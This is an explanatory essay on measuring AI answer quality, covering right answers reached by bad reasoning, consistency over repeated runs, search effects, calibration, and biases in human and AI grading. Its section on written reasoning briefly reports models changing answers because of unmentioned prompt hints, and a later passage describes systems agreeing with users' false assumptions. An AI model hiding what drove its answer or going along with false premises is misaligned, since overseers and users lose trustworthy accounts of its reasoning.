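Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had the wrong answer and 154 had the right one. Of the 154 with the right answer, 130 had no false step and 24 (about 16%) had at least one, though most of these mistakes did little harm.

| Mistake in a solution with the right answer | Solutions |
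|---|---|
| In an attempt the model abandoned, or corrected before the end | 8 |
| In a side claim | 7 |
| In a calculation or algebra, without changing the requested answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

One of the two failed arguments was about a mute on the bridge of a violin. The question listed three quantities and asked whether the last, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The model answered "down" and gave as its reason that the amplitude decreases, but the amplitude was a different item on the list. The answer was still correct, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

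The other question, from theoretical physics, was how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. The model's argument was that all the values except zero come in identical pairs, and it counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The pair is actually two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was correct. The model had reached a true conclusion from a false premise, much as Smith does in Gettier's example of the ten coins.

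The line between harmless and fatal mistakes is less clear than the table suggests. The pair of values could arguably be grouped with the seven harmless calculation errors, since the count is the same whether or not the two values are identical. Some of those seven answers probably relied on the faulty calculation and came out right only because the question didn't need much precision. The number of right answers that depended on a mistake could range from one to nine, based on how strictly an evaluator defines "depends on".

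Reviewers also disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, and two AI models separately debated all of them. On the solutions that both sides covered, they agreed 96% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79% of the time on whether there was any error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with the 15% expected from picking at random. The lead author had to settle disagreements on 16 of the 24 solutions, and did so without seeing which side had proposed which label.

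The reference answers also needed checking. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the exam's physics questions closely and found that 16 reference answers were wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept, which affected 42 of the 237 solutions.

### Why the reasoning comes before the key

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether having the right answer helps a checker find errors. Eight AI graders read each solution once without the reference answer and once with it. With the answer supplied, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged as containing an error rose by 29.9 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained a mistake, the share flagged changed by −8.3 points, with a margin of error from −19.6 to +3.0. This shows no sign of improvement, and 24 solutions are too few to establish a decline.

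The overall score did not show this. Yeadon and colleagues average the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags and the share of clean ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The eight graders' average rose from 64% to 80% when they had the reference answer. But a rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged any solution whose answer didn't match the key would score 89%. It would catch all 83 flawed solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 with correct answers, or 78% of the flawed solutions, and it would pass all 130 clean ones.

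The graders' ability to find the mistake improved much less. They correctly identified the first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions without the key and 38% with it. The instructions included a warning that a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, but it evidently didn't help much.

An evaluator should therefore judge the steps before looking at the answer key, write down the verdict, and only then compare the answers. This probably applies to human evaluators too. Yeadon and colleagues note that they had the reference answers when they set the correct labels, which could have made subtle errors in right answers easier to miss. If so, the true number is higher than 24. Fluent reasoning can also sway AI graders even when it is wrong.

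### Why the rates differ

Other studies give very different impressions of how often right answers rest on bad reasoning. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four fairly small open models on 108 multiple-choice questions from the exam that doctors in Spain take to train as specialists. The models gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and an AI grader compared these reasons with commentary by physicians. In 13% to 38% of correct answers, depending on the model, at least one wrong option was rejected for an unsound reason. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had the highest rate.

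One question described a former smoker with lung disease whose fingertips had recently begun to swell, a sign known as clubbing. The correct answer was lung cancer. One model chose it but ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing, though it is a classic cause. The physician's explanation was that the other conditions don't cause clubbing so suddenly.

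No physician checked the AI grader, and it made at least one systematic mistake. When a model correctly rejected an option stating that something was unlikely, and explained that it was likely, the grader sometimes marked the reasoning wrong. The true rates of faulty reasoning may therefore be lower.

By contrast, *ReasoningFlow*, by Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), found that in models trained to reason at length, most false steps played no part in reaching the final answer. The study split 1,260 pieces of AI reasoning into about 248,000 steps and recorded how each step related to earlier ones, for example by drawing a conclusion from them or contradicting them, so that an answer could be traced back to the steps it uses.

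| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Right answers with any false step | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Right answers whose argument fails | 1% |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Right answers with an unsound reason for rejecting an option | 13–38% |
| Lee and colleagues | False steps that the answer never uses | Most |

These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues count steps, while the other two studies count answers. An answer with many steps can easily contain a mistake even if each step is usually right. If every step has an independent 95% chance of being sound, a three-step answer will contain at least one mistake 14% of the time, and a ten-step answer 40% of the time.

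The definitions of a mistake differ too. The Spanish study counts a reason as a mistake if it is unsupported, irrelevant or too vague, while the physics study accepts an unsupported claim if it is plausible. The smaller medical models answered directly, without long reasoning that might have exposed their errors.

The texts are also very different. The models wrote up the 24 flawed physics solutions as finished work, with a median of 10 steps. In *ReasoningFlow*, the model QwQ averaged 456 steps per competition maths problem, including false starts. Across the study, models checked a recent step about 19 times per problem, so their reasoning contains many mistakes that they had already corrected.

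The claim that most false steps go unused also depends on AI labels. A Gemini model identified the links between steps, and its labels agreed only moderately with human labels, scoring 0.646 where 1 is perfect. If it missed a link, a mistake that the answer relied on would look unused. When the researchers instead corrected the AI labels by hand, agreement was 0.869, but people who start from a model's labels may well leave some of its errors in place.

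The medical rate is the hardest to interpret because a bad reason for rejecting an option doesn't always undermine the answer. The model's mistake about fibrosis is incidental if it has strong positive evidence for lung cancer, but invalidates its reasoning if it reached lung cancer by ruling out everything else. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues don't separate these cases, so 13–38% is not an estimate of how many correct answers were lucky.

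### What written reasoning shows about the model

A sound argument, like a good link, is useful to a reader whatever produced it. Anyone can work out from the date of Marley's death and the anniversary that the museum opened in 1986. If the argument fails, the reader needs another reason to believe the answer, even if the model relied on a good one that it left out.

The written steps are much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Lee and colleagues compared the logical links in the text with measurements of how strongly one step influenced another inside the model, and the two didn't match. Wallat and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models changed their answers because of hints in the prompt without mentioning the hints in their reasoning. They also cite work suggesting that models rely heavily on their written steps for some tasks, but for others produce them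 when the answer is already determined.

Asking for an explanation can change the answer. On the same 108 medical questions, Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 77% when it only had to pick an option and 62% when it had to give a reason for each option. The other three models lost 4 or 5 percentage points. The reasons a model gives therefore can't fully explain how it answers when nobody asks for them. Its confidence doesn't help identify unsound reasons either, because all four models were about as confident in correct answers with an unsound reason as in those without one.

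A developer can test written reasoning much as they would test a citation, by changing a step and letting the model continue from there. If the conclusion changes too, it probably depended on that step. If it stays the same, the model may not have been using its written reasoning, or it may have detected the error and corrected for it.

Someone without that access can still ask another question for which the faulty reason would give a wrong answer, and do so more than once. In the clubbing case, the question could describe a patient with pulmonary fibrosis whose fingertips had changed slowly over several years. A model that really relies on the false claim about fibrosis should tend to answer incorrectly.

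## Testing whether the system would be right again

One correct answer is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose one system gives the correct opening year for 95% of museums, and another picks at random between two years, one of them correct. If an evaluator initially thinks each system is equally likely to be answering, a correct year for the Marley museum moves the odds to only 1.9 to 1 in favour of the better system. Correct answers on five different museums would move them to about 25 to 1.

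An evaluator who has only one question can still test the system by asking it again, first unchanged and then with small changes.

| Trial | Example | What a reliable system does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | "When did Bob Marley's home become a museum?", ten times | Gives 1986 every time |
| Reword it | "What year did the Bob Marley Museum open?" | Still gives 1986 |
| Add an irrelevant detail | "My sister loved the gift shop. When did the museum open?" | Still gives 1986 |
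| Add a false assumption | "Why did the museum wait until 1987 to open?" | Corrects the year |
| Change the search results | Remove the Gleaner's report, or add a blog that gives 1987 | Gives 1986 if the other evidence is good enough, and otherwise admits doubt |
| Ask a close variant with a different answer | "In what year did the museum turn ten?" | Gives 1996 |

The unchanged repeats come first because they show how much the answers vary when the question stays the same. Each run should start in a new conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.

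### Being right every time

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all questions and runs. A stricter measure, which researchers call pass^k, is the probability that the system is right in all *k* runs of a question. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer to a particular question, and the runs are independent, then

average accuracy = average of *p* over all questions

pass^k = average of *p*^k over all questions.

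Two systems can both average 80% even if one is steady and the other erratic. The steady system gets the same 80% of questions right in every run, while the erratic system gets each question right in 80% of runs.

| Result over five runs | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right every time | 80% | 33% |
| Right at least once | 80% | 99.97% |
| Most common answer is right, if all wrong answers are the same | 80% | 94% |

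The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power. These two systems are the extremes, so any system that averages 80% will be right all five times on between 33% and 80% of questions.

The steady system is perfectly consistent and still wrong about a fifth of the questions. The erratic system does much worse on pass^k, but a user who asks five times and takes the most common answer will do better with it. For someone who asks only once, the two are equally good.

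Being right at least once is a poor measure of knowledge. A system that picks at random between 1986 and 1987 has a 97% chance of giving the right year at least once in five tries.

Five correct repeats aren't strong evidence that a system is reliable, since one that is right 55% of the time will get five in a row right about one time in 20. Comparing two similar systems can take many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of coding agents on 500 tasks, in which detecting a two-point gain in accuracy took about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36.

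### The Washington State University study

In *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from published papers and asked whether each was true or false. They repeated every prompt ten times, with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. The hypotheses came from nine marketing and business journals, although HealthDay (2026) presented the study in March 2026 as a test of scientific and medical claims.

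| Result | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right and some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Accuracy on hypotheses the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |

GPT-5 mini was much closer to the steady system than to the erratic one. It gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the hypotheses, though Cicek, the lead author, said there were "several cases where there were five true, five false". It was right all ten times on 73%, the figure given in Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D*. If it had had an 80% chance of being right each time on every hypothesis, it would have been right all ten times on only 11%.

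Cicek and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times to detect unstable answers. That would have revealed the reversals, but it would have missed about 70% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, which were on hypotheses it got wrong all ten times. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 84% of the time, barely better than the 80% for a single answer.

The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 mini scored 80% overall but only 16.4% on unsupported hypotheses, so at most about 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues lower the 80% to 60% to allow for guessing, but they assume that a guesser is right half the time. They also warn that a published study's finding for or against a hypothesis doesn't establish whether it is true, so the answers used for scoring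 are uncertain.

### Repeating a question when the system searches

A search-based system has more ways to vary, because it may write different queries or find different pages each time. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested a system at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each and recorded whether it retrieved the page listed in their answer key.

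The system found the listed page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of the questions and every time for 50.9%. It never found the page for the remaining 30.6%, although it may have found the answer on another one. Gupta and colleagues stress the gap between 69.4% and 50.9%, but the result was the same in all ten runs for more than 80% of the questions.

The answers also varied. An AI grader compared every pair of answers to the same question, and about 24% of the pairs did not convey the same answer. In 44% of those pairs, the two runs first diverged in how they searched, often in the number of searches they started with. Gupta and colleagues conclude that search planning is the main cause of inconsistency. However, they attribute each pair to the first difference they find, which favours early steps. They also leave out the pairs whose answers agreed.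 If searches differed just as often in those pairs, search planning may not be the cause. In 185 pairs, the answers directly contradicted each other even though the searches were the same.

The cited sources can change far more than the answers. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent one cybersecurity prompt ten times. For each pair of reports, they measured overlap by dividing the number of items in both reports by the number in either. The overlap was typically 12% for the names mentioned, such as companies and hacker groups, and just over 1% for the web addresses cited. The median report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would typically share only one or two. The study used a single open-ended prompt, and a different page may support the same claim equally well.

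The sources are more stable on a narrower search. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, asked each question three times. In the audit's set of large communities, the tool returned identical sources all three times for 27% of the questions.

Different sources aren't necessarily a problem for a user who asks the same question twice. If both replies give 1986 and cite independent pages, the user has more evidence than if both cite the Gleaner. A change in sources is more worrying when nobody saves them, because another user may be unable to find the pages behind the first answer.

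Search can also make the answer itself less consistent. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions three times each, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which developers use. The questions included some from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety question. The table shows how often the three answers weren't all the same.

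| Test and access | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, website | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| BBQ, API | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| SafetyBench, website | 12.3% | 8.4% |
| SafetyBench, API | 6.4% | 12.8% |

Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8 percentage points in all four cases when search was on. Most of these questions probably don't need a web search, so the result may not apply to questions about recent events. The website and the API shared only 4% of the pages they cited for the same question, so an evaluator who wants to know what ChatGPT's users see should test the website.

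### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual tests and two maths tests. An AI model reworded the questions, and two automatic checks removed any versions that seemed to change the meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions and agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing. The results for GPT-4.1 are typical of the stronger models.

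| Test | Accuracy on the original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions on which the result changed with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

The averages hardly change on the factual tests because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent.

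Faghih and colleagues describe models as alternating between right and wrong answers, with a "mismatch rate" of up to 23%. This is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. On the factual tests, it also counts switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA. It got only about 1% of the questions right, whether scored on the original wording or on the most common result, so nearly all of its mismatches must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

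One proposed remedy is to have the model reword the question before answering it. This raised GPT-4.1's share of correct answers on a SimpleQA sample from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no change in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which is a worse result for anyone who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

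### Irrelevant details and false assumptions

An irrelevant detail shouldn't change the answer, but it can. Faghih and colleagues cite *GSM-Symbolic*, which found that clauses with no bearing on a maths problem could cause large swings in performance. In a search-based system, the detail may also end up in the search query, so a user who mentions the gift shop could get pages about souvenirs.

Including a false assumption in a question tests whether the system corrects the user or goes along with the mistake. GPT-5 mini's strong bias toward "true" in the Washington State University study is a good reason to test this. One simple version is to ask in separate conversations whether the museum opened in 1986 and whether it opened in 1987. A system that answers yes to both is agreeing with the user, but an evaluator who asked only about 1986 would have marked it correct.

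### Changing the search results

Search engines add and drop pages all the time, so a system that uses one can change its answers even if the model stays the same. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a fixed collection of web pages. The model answered 400 questions twice using one-seventh of the collection and twice using all of it.

An AI grader judged whether the answers had the same meaning. Answers based on different collections disagreed 21.1% of the time. But two answers based on the same collection, and the same retrieved text, already disagreed 10.9% of the time. Ning and Li subtract one from the other:

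excess change = disagreement between collections − disagreement between repeats.

The subtraction leaves about 10 percentage points. Without it, the larger collection would appear to have caused twice as much disagreement as it did. Comparing exact wording would have been even more misleading, because 75% of the repeats differed in wording when nothing had changed.

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but on 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and another both times with the large one. In one case, its answer changed from one ship, the *Devastator*, to another, the *Executor*. In another, it went from being unable to say who played Jill Bigelow in the TV series *Line of Duty* to correctly naming Polly Walker. On a set of 200 trivia questions, only five answers changed in this way.

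A developer can run the same trial by saving the search results, then removing the best page, changing the order or adding a page with a mistake. An outside evaluator usually can't control the results, but can repeat the test a month later, when they may have changed. A reliability score for a live search product should therefore carry a date.

### Asking a close variant

A close variant tests whether the answer changes when it should, whereas the other trials mostly test whether it stays the same when it should. A system that has only learned to connect "Marley" and "museum" with 1986 would pass every repeat and rewording, but would wrongly answer 1986 when asked what year the museum turned ten.

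Variants of a question are particularly useful when the original may have been in the model's training data. The evaluator can change a number in a maths problem or ask about a neighbouring year in a table. The new question should be roughly as hard as the old one, because a failure on a harder question is weak evidence about the first answer.

### Whether the confidence can be trusted

Repeated trials show how often a system is right, but a user with one answer needs to know whether to check it. The system's stated confidence can help if it is well calibrated. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical answers from a system that is right 80% of the time.

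| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, is an average of the gaps weighted by the number of answers in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |actual accuracy − stated confidence|.

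Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 percentage points. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so the underconfident answers in the bottom row don't cancel out the overconfident ones.

Suppose a user accepts every answer with 95% confidence and checks the rest. They would expect about 30 mistakes among the 600 answers they accept, but they would get 90. Of the 400 answers they check, the 100 with the lowest confidence would be less likely to contain a mistake than the other 300.

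Even a very accurate system can be badly calibrated. Suppose it gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. If it always reports 60% confidence, a cautious user will check all 1,000 answers to find the 50 mistakes. If it always reports 100%, the user may check none and miss all 50.

Good calibration isn't enough either, because confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A system that gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and gives 80% confidence for each has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 200 mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also warns that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

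Recent results are mixed. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16–29% of the questions right on a hard ten-option test were overconfident by 60 to 78 points on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested stronger models and found Claude Opus 4.6 consistently underconfident. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. A model's confidence in an answer may also be unrelated to whether the reasoning behind it is sound, as with the medical models that were just as confident when their reasoning was unsound.

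### Whether reliability is keeping up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran many of these trials on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** the agent gets similar results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
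- **Robustness:** it still succeeds when someone rewords the task, a tool fails or the data arrives in another format.
- **Predictability:** its confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures.
- **Safety:** it rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 research and reasoning tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety, which they report separately so that good averages don't hide rare disasters.

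Recent models were noticeably better calibrated but only slightly more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Many models still had trouble with reworded instructions, but most handled failing tools well.

The comparison with accuracy depends partly on how they measure consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share *p* of runs, the score for consistent outcomes is

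(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that goes from succeeding in 20% of runs to succeeding in 80% scores 0.36 both before and after, although it has become far more useful. Its pass^5 would rise from 0.03% to 33%. Some of the lag behind accuracy could therefore come from the formula. Outcomes make up only a third of the consistency score, so an agent that always finds the right answer but by different routes scores lower. The route matters to someone auditing the agent's steps, but much less to someone who just wants to know when a museum opened.

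Rabanser and colleagues used the least random setting on models that allowed it, and results still varied between identical runs. Faghih and colleagues relied on a similar setting to rule out random variation, so some of the changes they attribute to rewording may have been random.

Errors in the answer key can also distort these measures. A confident, correct agent will appear overconfident if the key marks its answer wrong. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Calibration looked much better on those 26 than on all 50.

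## How human and AI graders go wrong

Every score for correctness, support or reasoning comes from a person or an AI grader, and both make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly add noise. Halo effects, where a grader notices one quality and gives credit for another, are worse because they push scores in the same direction every time. For example, if an overview gives 1987 in a fluent paragraph with three links, the year looks checked, and a hurried grader may mark it correct.

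### What citations do to readers

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Among those who saw citations, a random group got links that belonged to other people's questions.

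The website searched for matching pages only after ChatGPT had written the answer, so every link was post-rationalised. Any extra trust came from the links, not from better answers.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, a small gain of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference between one citation and five was not significant.

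Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their results support this only weakly. After they adjusted for traits such as age and education, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and having random ones lowered it by 0.27. The net gain from random citations is therefore only about 0.13 points, which could easily be noise. Their only direct comparison covers random citations that people had checked, and those answers scored no higher than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73).

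The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although most people gave ten each. If 30% of the variation came from some people rating more generously than others, the margins of error would nearly double. The effect of having citations would probably still exceed the wider margins, but the difference between real and random citations might not.

Few people checked the citations. Each one was a small number that showed a web address when someone moved the mouse over it, and people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Even this is a loose measure of checking, because an address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. People who checked trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it. Those who saw a random address didn't trust the next few answers noticeably less.

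The experiment by Ding and colleagues is a good reason to hide links from anyone grading correctness, though it has two limits. Nobody in it was told to grade for truth, and the researchers didn't measure whether links made people accept more false answers.

### An answer with 48 missing links

Detailed instructions don't necessarily help. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal graded answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. In the second of three rounds, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 20 questions, including whether its references were real, credible and on topic.

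Evaluators gave high marks, averaging close to 5, to a DeepSeek reply with 48 missing links, apparently about the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. One evaluator noticed that some references were missing but remarked that the two available ones were credible. The links may have disappeared when a colleague copied the reply into the grading form, since a pasting mistake had already spoiled the citations in the first round.

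In the third round, the team asked about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place. Gemini described its outcomes and linked to credible pages about AI and democracy, but none of the pages mentioned the event. Not all the evaluators noticed. The credible sources made it easy to miss that they didn't support the answer and that the answer was false.

The evaluators also mixed up the criteria. They marked answers down for correctness when they wanted more depth, and judged groundedness by how complete an answer was. When asked whether a travel plan was relevant, one gave the lowest score because it lacked a train schedule, another gave a middling score for much the same reason, and the third gave the highest score without comment. They tended to like longer answers with more references. For the second round, Oliveira and colleagues removed the names of the criteria and left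 only the questions, but the evaluators still confused the criteria.

The form probably made this worse. Each evaluator had 560 ratings to give in that round alone (four chatbots × seven prompts × 20 questions), and it is much quicker to form one impression and repeat it than to judge each question separately.

Three evaluators from one university can show that these mistakes happen, but not how often. Without an independent answer key, two analysts from the same team decided what the evaluators had missed, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter didn't exist and then listed related UNESCO documents. The evaluators accepted this answer, and the analysts counted that as a failure.

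### When an AI grader reads the reasoning

AI graders don't get tired, but fluent text can mislead them too. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten models to judge answers without an answer key. Each grader saw the answer alone, and then with the answering model's reasoning.

The small model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table shows the share of its right answers and the share of its wrong answers that five of the graders each accepted, calculated from the published results.

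| Grader | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 97% | 77% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

The weak graders accepted nearly everything once they saw the reasoning. In one case, the answering model had to identify the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, built a plausible story from that mistake, and named Amanda Kessel instead of Lisa Stelly. Such reasoning can mislead a weak grader because each step fits the one before, even though the first is false.

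When Claude was given the reasoning, it rejected more answers, both right and wrong, including nearly half of the right ones. Tu and colleagues describe the strong graders as more selective. Claude's agreement with the answer key rose from 76% to 84%, but so few of the answers were right that a grader could have scored 77% by rejecting all of them. If right and wrong answers count equally, Claude's accuracy fell from 81% to 74% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 77%. Only DeepSeek's rose, from 73% to 76%.

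Strong graders could be persuaded too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all the graders accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. Placing the sentences at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek's from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers were right. Placing them at the end lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39%. When all four opening sentences were false, GPT-4o's rate was 23%, slightly higher than the 18% when they were true. Its acceptance rate seems to have depended more on the interruption than on whether the sentences were true.

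### Right answers with bad reasons

The answer key didn't help the graders of physics solutions spot mistakes behind right answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested something similar without a key. They had a model write a right answer with a deliberately flawed reason, then asked the same model to judge what it had written.

A score of 1 means the two steps agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. The average over ten models was 0.58, which for a yes-or-no judgement means agreeing about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The average rose to 0.79 when the answer and the reason were both wrong, so the flaw seems easier to recognise in that case. The average was −0.08 when the reason was merely incomplete.

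These scores don't measure how well models catch errors. Nobody checked whether the "flawed" reasons were flawed, so GPT-5 may have written sound ones and then correctly approved them. A model that tends to say yes can also score well if yes is the consistent reply, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they can't fully separate this habit from consistency. Each score for a single model comes from only a few dozen trials.

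A grader can agree with itself and still grade badly. In the same study, models with higher consistency scores across all the tests were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified. The pattern held between models but not within any one of them, and ten models are too few to show why.

### Scores that don't carry over

Many developers use cheaper programs instead of a large language model to score how well sources support a claim. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, published in June 2026, compares eight of these programs with human judgements. It measures how often a program gives a supported claim a higher score than an unsupported one, so a program that guesses would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. The table shows the results for four of the programs on two sets of answers.

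| Program | How it works | Short answers (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Counts shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore | Compares the meanings of words in context | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Entailment model | Judges whether one text follows from another | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MiniCheck | Checks claims against documents | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight programs on the short answers and close to guessing on the long ones. The same model was the best on another set of long answers, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. No program was close to the best on every dataset. On questions written by experts, the best program scored only 0.62.

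In the audit, using MiniCheck everywhere worked better than picking the program with the best average on other datasets, a rule a developer might reasonably follow. That rule fell short of the best choice for each new dataset by 0.172 on average, compared with only 0.044 for MiniCheck.

Word overlap does surprisingly well on the long answers, but a source can share most of a claim's words without supporting it. A blog post that says the Marley museum opened in 1987 contradicts the claim that it opened in 1986, even though the two share nearly every word.

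An AI grader avoided the collapse on long answers, but it wasn't the best in every case, cost about 100 times as much, and didn't always give the same score twice. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 also labeled 160 examples for the audit. They agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people, so agreement between two AI graders is weak evidence that either is right.

### Grading each quality blind

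Many of these mistakes happen because the grader sees something that has no bearing on the judgement. The simplest remedy is to hide it.

| Quality | Show the grader | Hide from the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The question, the direct answer and the answer key | Citations, reasoning and the rest of the reply |
| Support | One claim and the text of the pages cited for it | The answer key and the score for correctness |
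| Source quality | The page and the claim it is cited for | The answer key and the rest of the reply |
| Reasoning soundness | The question and the numbered steps | The answer key, the citations and the other scores |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Prepare a separate sheet for each quality, remove the names of the systems, and shuffle the answers.
2. Give each sheet to a different grader. For AI graders, use separate conversations and preferably different models.
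3. Record all the verdicts before anyone sees the scores for another quality.
4. Only then compare the reasoning verdicts with the answer key.
5. Have people check a random sample of each grader's verdicts without seeing them first.

It also makes sense not to let a model grade its own answers, though the evidence is mixed. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite studies in which AI graders favoured their own writing. But Tu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B accepted about the same share of its answers whether it judged them straight after writing them or as an outside grader.

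Jin and colleagues give the grader separate instructions for judging a page's content and details such as its author and date. They did this to fit long pages into the grader's context window, but it should also make the grader less likely to give a page a higher accuracy score because its author is respectable.

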